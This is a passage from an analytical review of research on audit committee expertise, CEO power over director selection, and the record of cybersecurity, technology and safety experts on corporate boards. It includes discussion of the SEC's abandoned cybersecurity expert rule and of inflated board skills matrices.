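| Experience | Companies with at least one such member | Average share of the committee | Estimated effect on unexplained accruals | Standard error |
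|---|---|---|---|---|
| External or internal audit | 31% | 8% | −6.3 | 3.4 |
| Other accounting | 84% | 44% | −6.4 | 12.8 |
| Finance | 95% | 59% | +9.2 | 12.5 |
| Chief executive | 71% | 33% | −1.0 | 2.0 |

The study's conclusion that only audit experience matters is stronger than its figures support. The estimate for other accounting experience is just as large but has a much larger standard error, so we can't tell from the data which of the two is better.

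The estimates are also implausibly large. Adding one former auditor to a committee of five would raise the share of former auditors by 0.2 and, by these estimates, lower unexplained accruals by about 1.25. But the average company's figure was only 0.12, and the measure can't go below zero. Half the companies were at 0.004 or less, so a few extreme cases probably dominate the result. The result is weak evidence that former auditors help, and it doesn't provide a usable estimate of how much.

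The failure of the "at least one" test still matters because most rules require at least one expert. But almost every committee already had someone with a finance background, so there were few companies without one for comparison. The study also counted an economics degree as financial expertise, and such a loose standard can hardly separate good committees from bad.

Puccia (2024), in *The Effect of Audit Committee Internal Audit Expertise on Financial Reporting*, studied a still narrower group, former internal auditors. Internal auditors test a company's controls and advise on how to fix them. They usually know a business's inner workings better than outside auditors do, and they see operating problems before these reach the accounts. In US data from 2005 to 2020, companies with former internal auditors on the audit committee were less likely to have a material misstatement and had less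 earnings management. A one-standard-deviation increase in their share of the committee reduced poor reporting by up to 19%.

This is some of the better evidence that a particular kind of experience matters. Puccia compared each company with its own past and adjusted for other accounting, audit, finance, legal and technology expertise on the committee. The link was strongest when internal audit had been a significant part of the director's career and when the director had more authority over the committee. We would expect both patterns if the experience itself made the difference. But a company might recruit a former internal auditor as part of a broader effort to improve its controls, which could explain some of the link.

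Experience in the company's industry can make accounting knowledge more useful. Software, drug and construction companies each face different problems in deciding when a sale counts as revenue, and a director who knows the general rule may not know how companies in the industry stretch it. Cohen and colleagues found in 2014 that companies whose audit committee members combined financial and industry expertise had less upward earnings management than companies whose committees had financial expertise alone. The companies with both kinds of expertise also paid their auditors relatively less for non-audit services, and such fees can compromise an auditor's independence.

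Kieback, Thomsen and Watrin (2022), in *Market reactions to the appointment of audit committee directors*, looked for the same pattern in German share prices. When a company appointed a financial expert who had worked in its industry, its shares rose 1.0% to 1.3%, depending on how many days the researchers counted. For financial experts from other industries, the rise was 0.3% to 0.6%, which was not statistically significant.

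The first group had only 29 appointments and the second had 41. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the gap between the groups could easily be chance, even though one result was statistically significant and the other was not. Splitting companies by how much they spent on research and development gives more persuasive evidence. At heavy spenders, which outsiders find harder to understand, shares rose more for financial experts with industry experience than for non-experts, and experts from other industries brought no gain. At light spenders, investors also welcomed financial experts from other industries.

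Industry experience also has drawbacks. A director who spent a career in the same business as the executives may regard their aggressive accounting as normal, and may know them socially. Kieback and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that such ties weaken oversight. Like the difficulty of recruiting, these drawbacks are an argument for the SEC's decision not to require industry experience.

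### After a mistake comes to light

The audit committee still has work to do after somebody finds an error. Since 2004, a US company that decides its past accounts are unreliable has had four business days to tell investors. It doesn't have to say how large the error is, because it may not know yet. Investors then wait for the corrected figures, a delay that analysts call the dark period.

*Bringing Darkness to Light* (Schmidt and Wilkins, 2013) studied 154 such restatements from 2004 to 2009. The average dark period was 92 days, and half lasted longer than 52 days. Dark periods were shorter when more of the committee's members were financial experts, but only if their expertise was in accounting. When the committee's chair was an accounting expert, the period was about 38% shorter, which would cut a 92-day wait to about 57 days. These estimates control for the size of the error, the number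 of years it covered, whether there was fraud, and several features of the company and its auditor.

In one of the study's examples, the audit committee of the electronics manufacturer Jabil Circuit used that time to review old sales to two customers with its lawyers, and they concluded that there was not enough evidence to support $6 million of revenue. A former auditor would know what evidence to expect for a sale, such as a signed order and a shipping record, and could tell fairly quickly that it was missing. The chair sets the committee's agenda and deals directly with the finance chief and the auditor, which may be why this knowledge made more difference when the chair had it.

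In *The Effects of Accounting Expertise of Board Committees*, Das, Gong and Li (2022) studied what happened to companies after they restated their accounts. When the audit committee had accounting expertise, share prices fell less on the news and the chief executive was less likely to leave. The SEC was more likely to bring an enforcement action over the accounts when the committee had non-accounting financial expertise.

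Directors who were bankers or chief executives may have let more serious errors through or handled the investigation badly, but the enforcement result may also reflect the SEC's preference for pursuing the kind of company that has many such directors. The result on whether companies kept their chief executives is also ambiguous. An accounting expert might correctly see that the error was honest and that nobody needed to go, but a committee that is too comfortable with management would also keep the chief executive. The benefits of accounting expertise weakened after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, when more companies had accounting experts and investors came to expect them.

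### Where the other types do as well

Supervisory experts have done better on some tasks, mostly those involving management. Hoitash and colleagues (2009) found that companies with either accounting or supervisory experts reported fewer serious control weaknesses. Accounting experts were associated with fewer weaknesses in particular accounts, such as the reserve for unpaid bills, while supervisory experts were associated with fewer weaknesses in how managers ran the company. Goh (2009) found that companies with financial experts fixed their control weaknesses faster, and that the non-accounting experts were responsible for the difference. Schmidt and Wilkins point out that the two studies are hard to compare because they used different kinds of control reports.

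Fixing a weak control often means hiring staff, changing who reports to whom and making managers follow a procedure they dislike. A former chief executive has done all of that many times. These results therefore fit the explanation based on task experience better than a simple ranking with accountants at the top.

Not all the evidence favours accounting experts over other experts. *Audit committee experts and earnings quality* (Puat Nelson and Devi, 2013) found less earnings management with both accounting and non-accounting experts in the 2008 accounts of 300 large companies. Szerwo found that accounting experts did no better than other financial experts in the years after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and he doubts that a narrower definition of financial expert would improve accounts. Outside the United States, the evidence for any kind of expertise is mixed. The European study cites research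 that found no link in Britain, Belgium, France or Australia, though studies of China and Jordan did find one.

Some of this conflict comes from how researchers classify people. The European study would count a retired chief executive with an accounting degree who never held a finance job as both an accounting expert and a supervisory one. Schmidt and Wilkins would count her as a non-accounting expert, and only if the company had named her as its financial expert. Kieback and colleagues would group her with career auditors if she had actively supervised finance staff. Studies that count degrees, or that combine the types of expert, will tend to find smaller differences between those types even if experience matters a great deal.

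Relying on the company's own label causes a further problem. In the sample that Carcello and colleagues used, 57 companies said they had no financial expert. None seemed to have a qualified accounting expert on the audit committee, but some had directors with much the same backgrounds as the non-accounting experts other companies had named. A comparison of companies with and without a named supervisory expert is therefore partly a comparison of similar directors with and without the title, and it would find little difference even if those directors were doing some good in both groups.

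## Does an expert director help when the chief executive holds the power?

An expert director seems to help less as the chief executive's power grows, and may not help at all under the most powerful chief executives. Companies run by powerful executives are also less likely to appoint an accounting expert. The evidence is again mostly correlational, but it comes from several teams that measured power in different ways. Researchers agree less about whether an expert does more good at a well-governed company, where other directors will back her, or at a badly governed one, where nobody else is checking the accounts.

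### Passing the independence tests

A director can pass the NYSE's independence tests and still be badly placed to challenge the chief executive. The chief executive may have picked her for the board, or she may lack the standing to contradict an executive and have the other directors take her seriously.

Suppose a retired controller on the manufacturer's audit committee notices that the reserve for unpaid bills has fallen from $5 million to $3 million. She could count as independent even if the chief executive is an old friend who suggested her for the seat, but she may then accept his first explanation. If she has no such tie to him, she may challenge the explanation and be overruled, because the other directors run large companies themselves and trust his judgment over a former controller's.

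Such friendships are common. CPA Practice Advisor (2014) described a study of about 2,000 US companies, almost 40% of which had audit committee members with social ties to the chief executive. On those committees, nearly half the members had such ties on average. The friendships came from belonging to the same elite club, leisure group or charity board.

### Who chooses the directors

Chief executives once chose directors quite openly. Some sat on the nominating committee, which proposes new directors, and some companies had no such committee. In both situations, according to *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, companies appointed fewer independent directors and more outsiders with conflicts of interest. When they appointed an independent director, the share price reacted significantly less favorably than at companies where the chief executive had no part in the choice.

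In November 2003 the stock exchanges gave independent directors control of nominations, but chief executives seem to have kept a less formal influence. *CEO power and the strategic selection of accounting financial experts* (Bedford, Ghannam and colleagues, 2023) cites two sets of interviews with directors. In one, 73% said that chief executives influenced the selection of audit committee members. In the other, 53% said that chief executives had significant influence over nominations, and one director thought they had "too much".

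Zhongxia Ye, who worked on the second set of interviews, told UTSA (2015) that although the law requires committee members to be independent, "In reality, they may not be." But according to Kennesaw State University (2015), her team also found that companies approved the chief executive's candidates only 36% of the time and that the chief executive's influence had declined over the years.

Bedford and colleagues tested whether this influence keeps accounting experts off audit committees. They used 21,039 yearly observations of US companies from 2006 to 2017 and scored each chief executive's power on five measures: formal position, shareholding (the kind of power Zuckerberg has at Meta), expertise, personal prestige, and social ties to the directors on the nominating committee.

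The average company had a 13% chance of appointing an accounting expert. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of chief executive power cut that chance by 23%, to about 10%. The difference is modest in any one year but would add up over a decade of appointments. Accounting experts matter here because they can stop serious manipulation as well as small adjustments. Bedford and colleagues cite *CEO Involvement in Selecting Board Members, Audit Committee Effectiveness, and Restatements* (Carcello, Neal and colleagues, 2011) for this point.

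A powerful chief executive who has to accept an expert on the board may still prefer one who is unlikely to challenge them. Warren Buffett, who ran Berkshire Hathaway, wrote in 2020 that chief executives look for "cocker spaniels" as directors and quietly pass over the "pit bulls". Consistent with this, accounting experts on the audit committee were less likely to be experienced, of high status and socially unconnected to the chief executive when the chief executive was powerful. Experts with those qualities were also less likely to chair the committee. When the committee lacked such experts, companies with powerful chief executives more often used accruals to meet or just beat analysts' profit forecasts.

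Public embarrassment can override the chief executive's preference. Groupon, the online discount company, had no accounting expert on its audit committee when it had to restate its accounts in 2012. The press, accountants and academics criticized the company, and within months it appointed a former vice chair of the audit firm Deloitte to lead the committee.

The same pattern could arise if experts avoided domineering chief executives, which would be another form of the selection problem. Bedford and colleagues looked for three signs of this:

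- Experts worried about their reputations should mind a powerful chief executive less at a respected company with little risk of lawsuits, so the shortage of experts should be smaller there.
- Those who had joined a company with a powerful chief executive should leave more often.
- They should also demand higher pay.

They found none of these. The tests are indirect because no database records the invitations that experts turned down, but the results make avoidance less likely to be the main explanation. Social ties between the chief executive and the nominating committee were an important predictor of whether a company had an accounting expert, which also points toward the chief executive's influence.

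### Directors who arrived after the chief executive

Another way to detect a chief executive's influence is to look at when directors joined the board. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, call directors co-opted if they joined after the current chief executive took office. They reason that such directors may feel some allegiance to the person in charge when they were appointed. Suppose a ten-member board has eight independent directors, six of whom joined after the chief executive. The usual measure of independence is 80%, but it falls to 20% if we count only the independent directors who joined before the chief executive.

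The stricter measure better explained how closely boards supervised their chief executives. As the co-opted share of a board rose, the chief executive became less likely to lose the job over poor results. The chief executive's pay also rose, without a matching increase in how much of it depended on performance.

Cassell, Myers and colleagues (2018), in *The Monitoring Effectiveness of Co-opted Audit Committees*, found that companies had more misstatements and larger unexplained accruals when a larger share of their audit committee members had joined the board after the chief executive took office.

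Co-option is only a rough measure of whether the chief executive chose the directors, because a director may have joined during his tenure over his objections. The measure also rises almost automatically with time, because a chief executive who has been in office for fifteen years will have outlasted most of the directors who hired him. Some of the difference could therefore come from long-serving chief executives rather than their directors, since those executives may have grown overconfident or have old decisions to defend.

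The chief executive's power also matters after directors join the board. In *CEO Power, Internal Control Quality, and Audit Committee Effectiveness*, Lisic, Neal and colleagues (2016) built an index of power from ten characteristics of the chief executive and compared it with weaknesses in the company's internal controls. Every audit committee member in their sample was an independent director, so differences in formal independence can't explain the results.

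Lisic and colleagues found that where the chief executive had little power, companies with more financial expertise on the audit committee had fewer control weaknesses. The link faded steadily as the chief executive's power increased, and disappeared when it was high enough. It faded more noticeably at companies whose chief executives profited more from trading in the company's shares, as we would expect if those executives had more to hide. The chief executive's part in selecting directors did not explain the pattern, so an expert whom the chief executive had no hand in choosing may still be ineffective if the chief executive dominates the company.

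### Expertise and standing

Auditors have sometimes found problems but lacked the standing to make clients correct them. Arthur Andersen found numerous misstatements when it audited the waste company Waste Management, but could not get the company to correct them. In a lawsuit over an Ernst & Young audit, a US court found that the auditors had uncovered virtually all the accounting violations later corrected. The court attributed the audit's failure to their "seeming spinelessness" in dealing with the client.

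Badolato, Donelson and Ege (2013) recount both cases in *Audit Committee Financial Expertise and Earnings Management* and test whether audit committees have the same problem. Their measure of standing, which they call status, has three parts: seats on other public companies' boards, seats on private companies' boards, and degrees from elite universities. For each part, they subtracted the average for the chief executive and finance chief from the audit committee's average. A committee had high relative status if the difference was above the median on all three parts. A committee can therefore lose its high relative status without changing members, for example if the chief executive joins several prominent boards.

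The study covers 29,074 yearly observations from 2001 to 2008. Its main outcome is irregularities, meaning misstatements that led to government action for intentional misconduct or to a settled shareholder lawsuit over the accounts. Irregularities occurred in 2.8% of the observations.

Expertise had a detectable relationship with irregularities only when combined with high status. Companies with high-status committees were 0.5 percentage points less likely to have an irregularity. The difference was 1.3 points in a smaller sample of mostly larger companies with data on takeover defenses and similar provisions.

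The 0.5-point figure appears to describe a committee on which every member is an expert. It is the sum of two estimates: high status by itself went with a 2.1-point increase in the chance of an irregularity, and high status combined with a fully expert committee went with a 2.6-point decrease. On the average committee, only a little over half the members were experts. A rough straight-line calculation gives such a committee about 1.4 points of the decrease, too little to offset the increase. High status would go with a lower chance of an irregularity only where at least about four-fifths of the members were experts.

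The evidence that experts do more good on high-status committees is stronger than the evidence that high-status committees have fewer irregularities. Replacing one non-expert with an expert on a four-person committee was associated with a drop in the risk of irregularities that was about 0.65 percentage points larger if the committee had high status. That is a large difference, since the average risk was 2.8%.

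However, companies with more experts on the committee had smaller unexplained accruals regardless of status, and high status added to the effect. Perhaps a director needs less authority to question an ordinary estimate than to confront someone who is lying. Neither expertise nor its combination with status was significantly linked to honest errors. This fits the explanation too, since executives have less reason to fight over a mistake they didn't intend.

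The benefit came from the status of the whole committee. Badolato and colleagues found no such benefit from the status of the committee's chair alone, or of independent directors outside the committee. One high-status chair may not be enough if the other members defer to management.

### What happened to status after the 2002 Act

The average share of audit committee members with financial expertise rose from 48.7% in 2001 to 59.5% in 2008, while the average status of committees relative to management fell. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act may have caused both changes. Committees stayed about the same size, so companies appear to have replaced prominent directors with accounting and finance experts.

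Accounting experts lowered a committee's relative status, while supervisory and finance experts raised it. A retired audit partner usually sits on fewer boards than a retired chief executive. When Badolato and colleagues analyzed each type separately, they linked only supervisory experts to fewer irregularities, and only on high-status committees. They suggest that pressure to appoint accountants may have made some committees worse at deterring fraud, and that the SEC may have done some good by widening its definition of an expert.

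Most comparisons of expert types imply the opposite, since accounting experts have the better record on routine accounts. The two kinds of expert may be good at different things. An accountant is more likely to see that a reserve is wrong, and a former chief executive with many directorships may be harder to bully once someone has pointed out the error. A committee with both would then have an advantage over a committee with only one, although the study did not test that combination.

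The measure of status is also questionable. Badolato and colleagues count seats on other boards as a source of authority. Dhaliwal and colleagues, however, found that accounting experts did more good when they held fewer of these seats, presumably because they had more time. Badolato and colleagues argue that most directors in their sample were not overstretched, but we can't tell from a count of board seats whether a director is respected or just busy.

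High-status directors may also avoid companies where they suspect fraud. To check, Badolato and colleagues estimated each company's risk of an irregularity from information available the year before a committee member joined or left. That risk did not predict how the committee's relative status changed. The combined effect of expertise and status also became stronger when they dropped the earliest years, so it did not come only from the period before the Act. These checks make the result more credible, but the risk estimate can only capture warning signs that appear in company data, and a well-connected director may hear of others.

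### What directors say about asking questions

The chair of one NYSE company's audit committee told Mark Beasley and colleagues, for a study published in 2009, that catching fraud was "totally beyond the competency of any audit committee member". The chair thought the committee had to rely on its judgment of management's integrity. If the chair is right, a committee works mainly by discouraging fraud, and the executives' opinion of its members matters as much as what those members know.

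A finance director at another company told researchers that the committee members there were strong characters who knew what was going on, and that "no one would dream of pulling a fast one on any of them." The remark describes people with both knowledge and standing, the combination that Badolato and colleagues tried to measure.

Other committees seem to follow procedures without exercising much real oversight. Several of the audit committee members Beasley's team interviewed believed some companies look for directors who are independent in name only. Badolato and colleagues cite those interviews, along with a 2010 study of auditors' experiences by Jeffrey Cohen and colleagues, as evidence that committees under the same rules still differ substantially in how they operate.

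If an audit committee became a formality, the board's governance committee would usually be responsible for noticing. But Cunningham, Hayne and colleagues, who spoke to directors, heads of internal audit and other specialists, found that governance committees concentrate on legal compliance, such as drafting charters, and don't systematically evaluate whether the company's governance works. The obstacles to evaluating it included the chief executive's involvement and fear of lawsuits.

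We can't tell from interviews how common any of this is. Directors have reasons to describe their own committee as tough and other people's as weak, and those who agree to an interview may be unusually conscientious. Interviews are more useful for explaining how a committee could meet every formal requirement and still fail to challenge anyone.

### Does an expert need good governance or make up for bad governance?

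Which companies should have to appoint an expert depends partly on whether expertise and good governance are complements or substitutes. If they are complements, each makes the other more valuable, so an expert is most useful on a strong board, which will act on the expert's warnings. An expert requirement would then be least useful at the companies with the worst boards, which are the ones a regulator worries about most. If they are substitutes, each can do the other's job, so an expert adds little where the board is already strong.

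The best-known evidence for substitutes is in *Audit Committee Financial Expertise, Competing Corporate Governance Mechanisms, and Earnings Management*, the 2006 working paper. Its regression estimates three effects on the size of a company's unexplained accruals:

accruals = b1 × expert + b2 × strong governance + b3 × (expert and strong governance) + other factors

Here "expert" and "strong governance" each equal 1 if the company has them and 0 if it doesn't, so the effect of an expert is b1 at a weakly governed company and b1 + b3 at a strongly governed one. The estimate of b1 was negative, so experts were associated with smaller accruals at weakly governed companies. The estimate of b3 was positive and roughly canceled out b1, and their sum, the effect at strongly governed companies, was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

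Rich found the opposite in his study of audit committee appointments, where the results were split even though the average showed no change. Using three measures of the accounts, he compared the three years before each appointment with the three years after, and companies that appointed an accounting expert with those that appointed someone else. In the table, a t-value above about 2 or below about -2 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

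| Extra change after appointing an accounting expert | Strong governance | Weak governance | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained accruals (lower means more cautious) | −0.060 (t = −1.78) | +0.068 (t = 1.45) | −0.128 (t = −2.21) |
| Share price response to unexpected profit (higher means more trust) | +0.088 (t = 2.30) | −0.081 (t = −2.60) | +0.175 (t = 3.40) |
| Accruals quality (higher is better) | +0.005 (t = 1.20) | −0.005 (t = −1.16) | +0.010 (t = 1.68) |

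All three measures show the same pattern, and the second shows it most clearly. When a strongly governed company announced a surprisingly good or bad profit, investors reacted more strongly after it had appointed an accounting expert than before, which suggests that they trusted the reported profit more. At weakly governed companies, investors reacted less strongly after the appointment. An expert is unlikely to have made the accounts less believable, so some of these companies may have appointed one because trouble was already visible.

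The share price study by DeFond and colleagues also suggests that expertise and good governance complement each other, since investors mainly welcomed accounting experts at well-governed companies. The working paper found the opposite, which needs explaining.

The studies seem to define good governance similarly. Their governance scores use mostly the same features and split companies at about the median. But the studies differ in what they count as better accounts. Rich treats a shift toward lower reported profit as an improvement, whereas the working paper treats any unexplained accrual as a bad sign, whether it raises or lowers profit. If a company's unexplained accruals went from zero to minus 6% of its assets, about the change Rich found at strongly governed companies, his measure would show better accounts and the working paper's would show worse ones.

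The working paper also covers only one year, so a badly governed company with an expert might have had cleaner accounts before the expert came. Rich's before-and-after design avoids this problem and is more convincing on this point. Neither study is precise, and only some of Rich's differences are statistically significant.

Another problem is that neither governance score includes the chief executive's power. A company could have a small board, a fully independent audit committee and large institutional shareholders, and still have a founder whom nobody contradicts. Lisic and colleagues measured power directly and found that expertise stopped helping when the chief executive had too much of it. This is evidence against the idea that an expert can make up for any weakness in governance.

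Both sides could be partly right if governance serves two purposes. One is to check the accounts, as a thorough internal audit department does, and an expert can replace or duplicate some of that work. The other is to restrain the chief executive, for example by letting independent directors remove him. An expert can't replace this restraint, because her own influence depends on it.

The working paper's findings on independence itself do match the other research. Of the 141 companies with an accounting expert, 130 had an independent one, with no job at the company and no other financial or personal tie to it. Independent experts were more strongly linked to smaller accruals, but the difference is significant at the 5% level only on a one-sided test, and only 11 companies had an accounting expert who wasn't independent. Senior executives of other companies made no detectable difference even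 when they were independent.

### The cost of learning about the company

An independent director starts with less information than the people she supervises. She may know exactly which customer files to request, but a controller who reports to the finance chief keeps them. Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas found in 2010 that adding outside directors improved performance where information about the company was easy to get and harmed it where information was hard to get.

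An outside director of a supermarket chain, for example, can visit its stores and compare its accounts with those of similar rivals. A company developing a single experimental drug may offer no such checks, so an outside director has to take much of what its scientists say on trust. A rule that replaces insiders with outsiders could improve supervision at the supermarket chain and weaken it at the drug company. The study examined outside directors and company performance, so it isn't direct evidence of how well financial experts prevent misstatements.

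Relevant experience makes monitoring easier. Wang, Xie and Zhu (2015), in *Industry Expertise of Independent Directors and Board Monitoring*, found significantly less earnings management at companies whose audit committees included independent directors with experience in the industry. Chief executives also received less excess pay when such directors made up more of the committee that sets pay. Sharing an industry background with the chief executive apparently did not make these directors more lenient on pay.

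A new director who knows the industry still has to learn about the company. Linda Myers, Roy Schmardebeck and Stefan Slavov noted on Columbia Law School's blog in 2021 that new audit committee chairs face an especially steep learning curve.

Bedford and colleagues cite earlier research arguing that powerful chief executives weaken experts on the audit committee by withholding financial information. An expert who depends on management for every document has to know what is missing before she can ask for it. Bedford and colleagues also point out that withholding information takes constant effort, which may be why some chief executives prefer to influence who joins the committee.

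This suggests a second explanation for the findings on co-opted directors. A director who joined the board before the chief executive doesn't owe him her seat, but she has also had longer to learn how the company works, and either might explain her closer supervision. Longer service isn't always an advantage, though, since Dhaliwal and colleagues found that accounting experts did more good when they had served at the company for less time.

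## What happened when boards added experts in technology, safety and risk?

Outside accounting, expert directors have a mixed record. Companies whose directors studied information technology seem to have fewer data breaches, and English hospitals with more doctors on their boards had better quality ratings. But US banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2008 crisis and did worse during it. Boeing promised in 2021 to put more aviation and safety experience on its board, and a panel blew out of one of its new airliners just over two years later. There is less research on these experts than on accounting experts, and most of it has the selection problem.

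Accounting experts also have firmer standards to check a company's decisions against. A director who suspects that a reserve for unpaid customer debts is too low can compare it with published accounting rules and customers' past defaults. No comparable standard sets how well a company should defend its computers or how much risk a bank should take. Experts in those fields have to rely more on their own judgment, which is harder for the other directors to check.

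### The cybersecurity rule that the SEC dropped

In March 2022 the SEC proposed rules for cybersecurity expertise much like its rules for financial expertise. Companies would have had to identify any directors with cybersecurity expertise in the annual report and in the notice shareholders receive before electing directors. A safe harbor would have protected those directors from extra liability, as one does for financial experts.

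The financial expert rule defined expertise, but the proposal only listed things a company might consider, such as past jobs and professional certificates. One commenter wanted expertise to require accreditation as a cybersecurity professional. The SEC also chose not to define "cybersecurity", because the industry had not agreed on an exact meaning and a definition could soon go out of date.

Supporters said investors needed the information to vote on directors. Many opponents replied that boards oversee many technical risks without a specialist in each. They also warned that there were too few qualified people, especially for small companies, and that money spent on a director might come out of the budget for defenses. Some feared that hackers or foreign governments would target anyone a company named as its expert.

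The SEC abandoned the idea in July 2023. In explaining the final rule, the SEC (2023) agreed that managers mostly design and run cybersecurity, and that directors with broad experience of risk and strategy can often oversee those managers. Companies now have to describe how the board oversees cyber risk and what relevant expertise their managers have. The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) welcomed the change and, according to Inside Cybersecurity, considered rules that affect who sits on a board "regulatory overreach" for this kind of risk.

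A better argument for treating financial and cybersecurity experts differently rests on executives' incentives. *Specialist Directors* (Shapira and Nili, 2024) points out that executives who want to inflate profit have a reason to keep accountants off the board, so without a rule a company may appoint too few. The same executives gain nothing from their company being hacked. If a cybersecurity expert would be worth having, they should want one, so no rule is necessary.

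This argument works best when the company bears the losses from its failures. If thieves steal customers' personal data, the customers bear some of the harm, and the company may spend less on security than they would like. The argument also assumes that a board without an expert can tell that it needs one.

### Boards that don't know what they are missing

*Inexpert Supervision*, a 2025 study of how boards oversee cybersecurity, concluded that directors without expertise in the subject often provided mostly symbolic oversight, even when they were diligent and did the same things as expert directors. The study drew on interviews with 20 directors, some of whom had cybersecurity expertise, and 18 executives and consultants who work with boards on the subject.

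Boards with and without expertise might both receive a report from the chief information security officer, the executive in charge of protecting the company's systems, and ask questions about it. Boards without expertise tended to ask "How are we doing?" or, after an attack on another company made the news, "Could that happen to us?" If the officer reports that 98% of the company's machines have the latest security updates, a director with no background in the subject may be reassured, while an expert would ask whether the other 2% include the server that holds the customer records.

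Some boards relied on the security officer to teach them about cyber risk and even how to oversee it. This gave the officer much of the control over what the board measured and how well the officer seemed to be doing. Expert directors, consultants and security officers widely believed that self-serving reports were a problem, but directors without expertise were less likely to think so.

The directors in these interviews deferred to security officers because they didn't know enough to do anything else. In studies of audit committees, directors often defer because the chief executive is powerful, but security officers usually have little power compared with directors or other senior executives.

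The directors without expertise generally thought they were doing an adequate job. NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025) found similar confidence among 160 directors, 75% of whom agreed that their board understood cybersecurity well enough to oversee it effectively. Only about 27% thought the board would benefit from recruiting an expert. Few of these boards probably had directors with much formal training in cybersecurity. An article republished by the American Association for Physician Leadership cites a study of 239 directors on cybersecurity committees at 62 companies, only one of whom had a formal education in the subject.

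The interviews may overstate the value of expertise, because experts, such as consultants who advise boards on security, have an interest in saying that it matters. The researchers also studied how directors behave, not how often their companies were hacked. Even if experts ask much better questions, the interviews don't show whether those questions prevent breaches.

### Do technology experts prevent breaches?

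Some boards set up technology committees to oversee computer systems and IT spending. Using data from 2005 to 2014, Julia Higgs and colleagues found in 2016 that companies with such a committee were more likely to report a security breach in a given year than companies without one. At first sight, this makes the committees look harmful.

One likely reason is that companies set up these committees because they have been attacked or expect to be. Suppose 200 companies are attractive targets with a 20% chance of a breach each year, and 800 others have a 5% chance. In each group, 100 companies set up a technology committee, which cuts their risk by a fifth.

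| | Companies | Breaches in a year | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a committee | 200 | 16 + 4 = 20 | 10% |
| Without a committee | 800 | 20 + 35 = 55 | about 7% |

Every committee in this example reduces risk, but companies with committees still have a higher breach rate because companies in danger are more likely to form them. This is the selection problem in reverse, and it makes technology committees look less effective than they are.

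A committee may also help the company notice more breaches. Intruders can remain in a network for months before anyone finds them, so a company that monitors its systems closely will have more breaches to report than one that doesn't. Studies of restatements have the same problem.

Higgs and colleagues found support for the first explanation. The extra breaches were mainly at companies whose committees were fairly new, and they involved attacks from outside. As a committee became established, its company became less likely to report a breach. Share prices also fell less after an outside attack if the company had a technology committee. But the committee may not have caused the improvement over time, because a company that sets one up after an unusually bad year will probably have a better year next, whatever the committee does.

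Studies of individual directors are more favorable. *Corporate Cybersecurity Governance*, an anonymous working paper, covers breaches that US public companies disclosed from 2010 to 2021. The researchers counted directors with at least one IT-related degree as IT experts. Companies with a larger share of these directors had fewer breaches, and their breaches exposed fewer records and cost less.

The difference was clearest for attacks that exploit human mistakes, such as being tricked into giving away a password (phishing) or leaving a system with the wrong security settings (misconfiguration). It was less clear for malware, which takes more technical defenses to stop. Companies with more IT-trained directors didn't spend more on IT, but they discussed cybersecurity more in their annual reports, which the researchers take as a sign of a more watchful culture. The directors seemed to help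 more when the company spent enough on IT.

Companies also added IT-trained directors after an attack and then suffered fewer breaches. The researchers describe this as learning from failure, but the number of breaches could again have just returned to normal after a bad year.

To deal with the selection problem, they used state laws that require companies to disclose data breaches. States adopted these laws in different years, and the local supply of IT-trained directors changed afterward. The test is valid only if the laws had no other effect on breaches, but they could easily have had one. A company that must disclose a breach has a reason to spend more on preventing one, and the laws may also change how many breaches become public.

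The measure of expertise is crude as well. It would count a director with a computing degree from 1985 but not a former head of security with a history degree. *The Influence of CEO and Board Information Technology Expertise* instead measures board expertise by whether a company shares directors with technology companies. Among Fortune 500 companies from 2009 to 2018, both these ties and having a chief executive who had worked in IT reduced the likelihood of a breach at larger companies compared with smaller ones. Each seemed to make the other more effective.

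IT expertise may also help with the accounts, since software now produces most of the numbers. *The Impact of Audit Committee Information Technology Expertise* (Russomanno, Michas and Ashraf, 2019) linked such expertise on the audit committee to more reliable and more timely financial reporting, including fewer material restatements. These findings concern accounting and provide little evidence about whether the company's data were safe.

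### Most of the new experts were not new

Although the SEC never adopted its cybersecurity proposal, companies had already begun to respond to it. Shapira and Nili read the annual notices to shareholders of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, for 2016, 2019 and 2022. They also read those of 100 companies chosen at random from the S&P 600, an index of small ones. From 2016 to 2022, the share of companies that published a skills matrix, a grid showing which directors have which skills, rose from 14% to 66% among large companies and from 2% to 36% among small ones.

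The number of directors with a specialist label at the large companies grew even faster.

| Directors listed with expertise in | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 25 | 200 | 723 |
| Safety | 9 | 39 | 189 |
| Diversity | 15 | 25 | 150 |
| Environmental, social and governance issues generally | 51 | 265 | 1,049 |

The small companies in the sample went from no cybersecurity experts in 2016 to 48 in 2022.

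Boards change slowly, so Shapira and Nili asked where more than 500 extra cybersecurity experts had come from in three years. All 723 experts sat at 149 companies, an average of almost five per board. For 570 of them, the label was new since 2019. In 348 cases, the company had added a cybersecurity row to its matrix, and in another 23, a director had ticked a box previously left blank. Only the remaining 199 had joined the board since 2019.

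Shapira and Nili then checked each director's biography in the same document. Only 275 of the 723 biographies suggested cybersecurity expertise. The other directors may have known something about the subject, but it was probably not a core part of their careers. Three directors of the electronics company TE Connectivity earned the label by completing a training program.

The reported number of boards with an expert therefore varies widely by source. *Inexpert Supervision* cites an analysis that found a cybersecurity expert on only 12% of S&P 500 boards, whereas the 149 companies in Shapira and Nili's data make up about 30% of the index. *The Gap Between Cybersecurity Oversight and Boardroom Expertise* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) reports that fewer than 15% of a random sample of 1,000 US public companies disclosed a director with cybersecurity experience, while all of them said they had a financial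 expert.

These experts are counted loosely for much the same reason that financial experts were. Directors usually tick the boxes for their own expertise, and a former chief executive who has dealt with a cyberattack may reasonably wonder whether that counts. When some directors tick a lot of boxes, their colleagues tend to do the same. "Everybody's checking every box," one member of a nominating committee told Shapira and Nili. Companies can also disagree about the same person. James Crown was a director of both JPMorgan and General Dynamics, but only JPMorgan listed him as having technology expertise.

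Some companies seem to have appointed experts for show. A consultant who finds directors for companies said that clients sometimes wanted to fill a gap in cybersecurity expertise "more for show than actual substance". Shapira and Nili warn that an impressive matrix of directors' skills may reduce the pressure on a company to change what it does. Their evidence comes from six interviews and some examples, so we can't tell how common this is.

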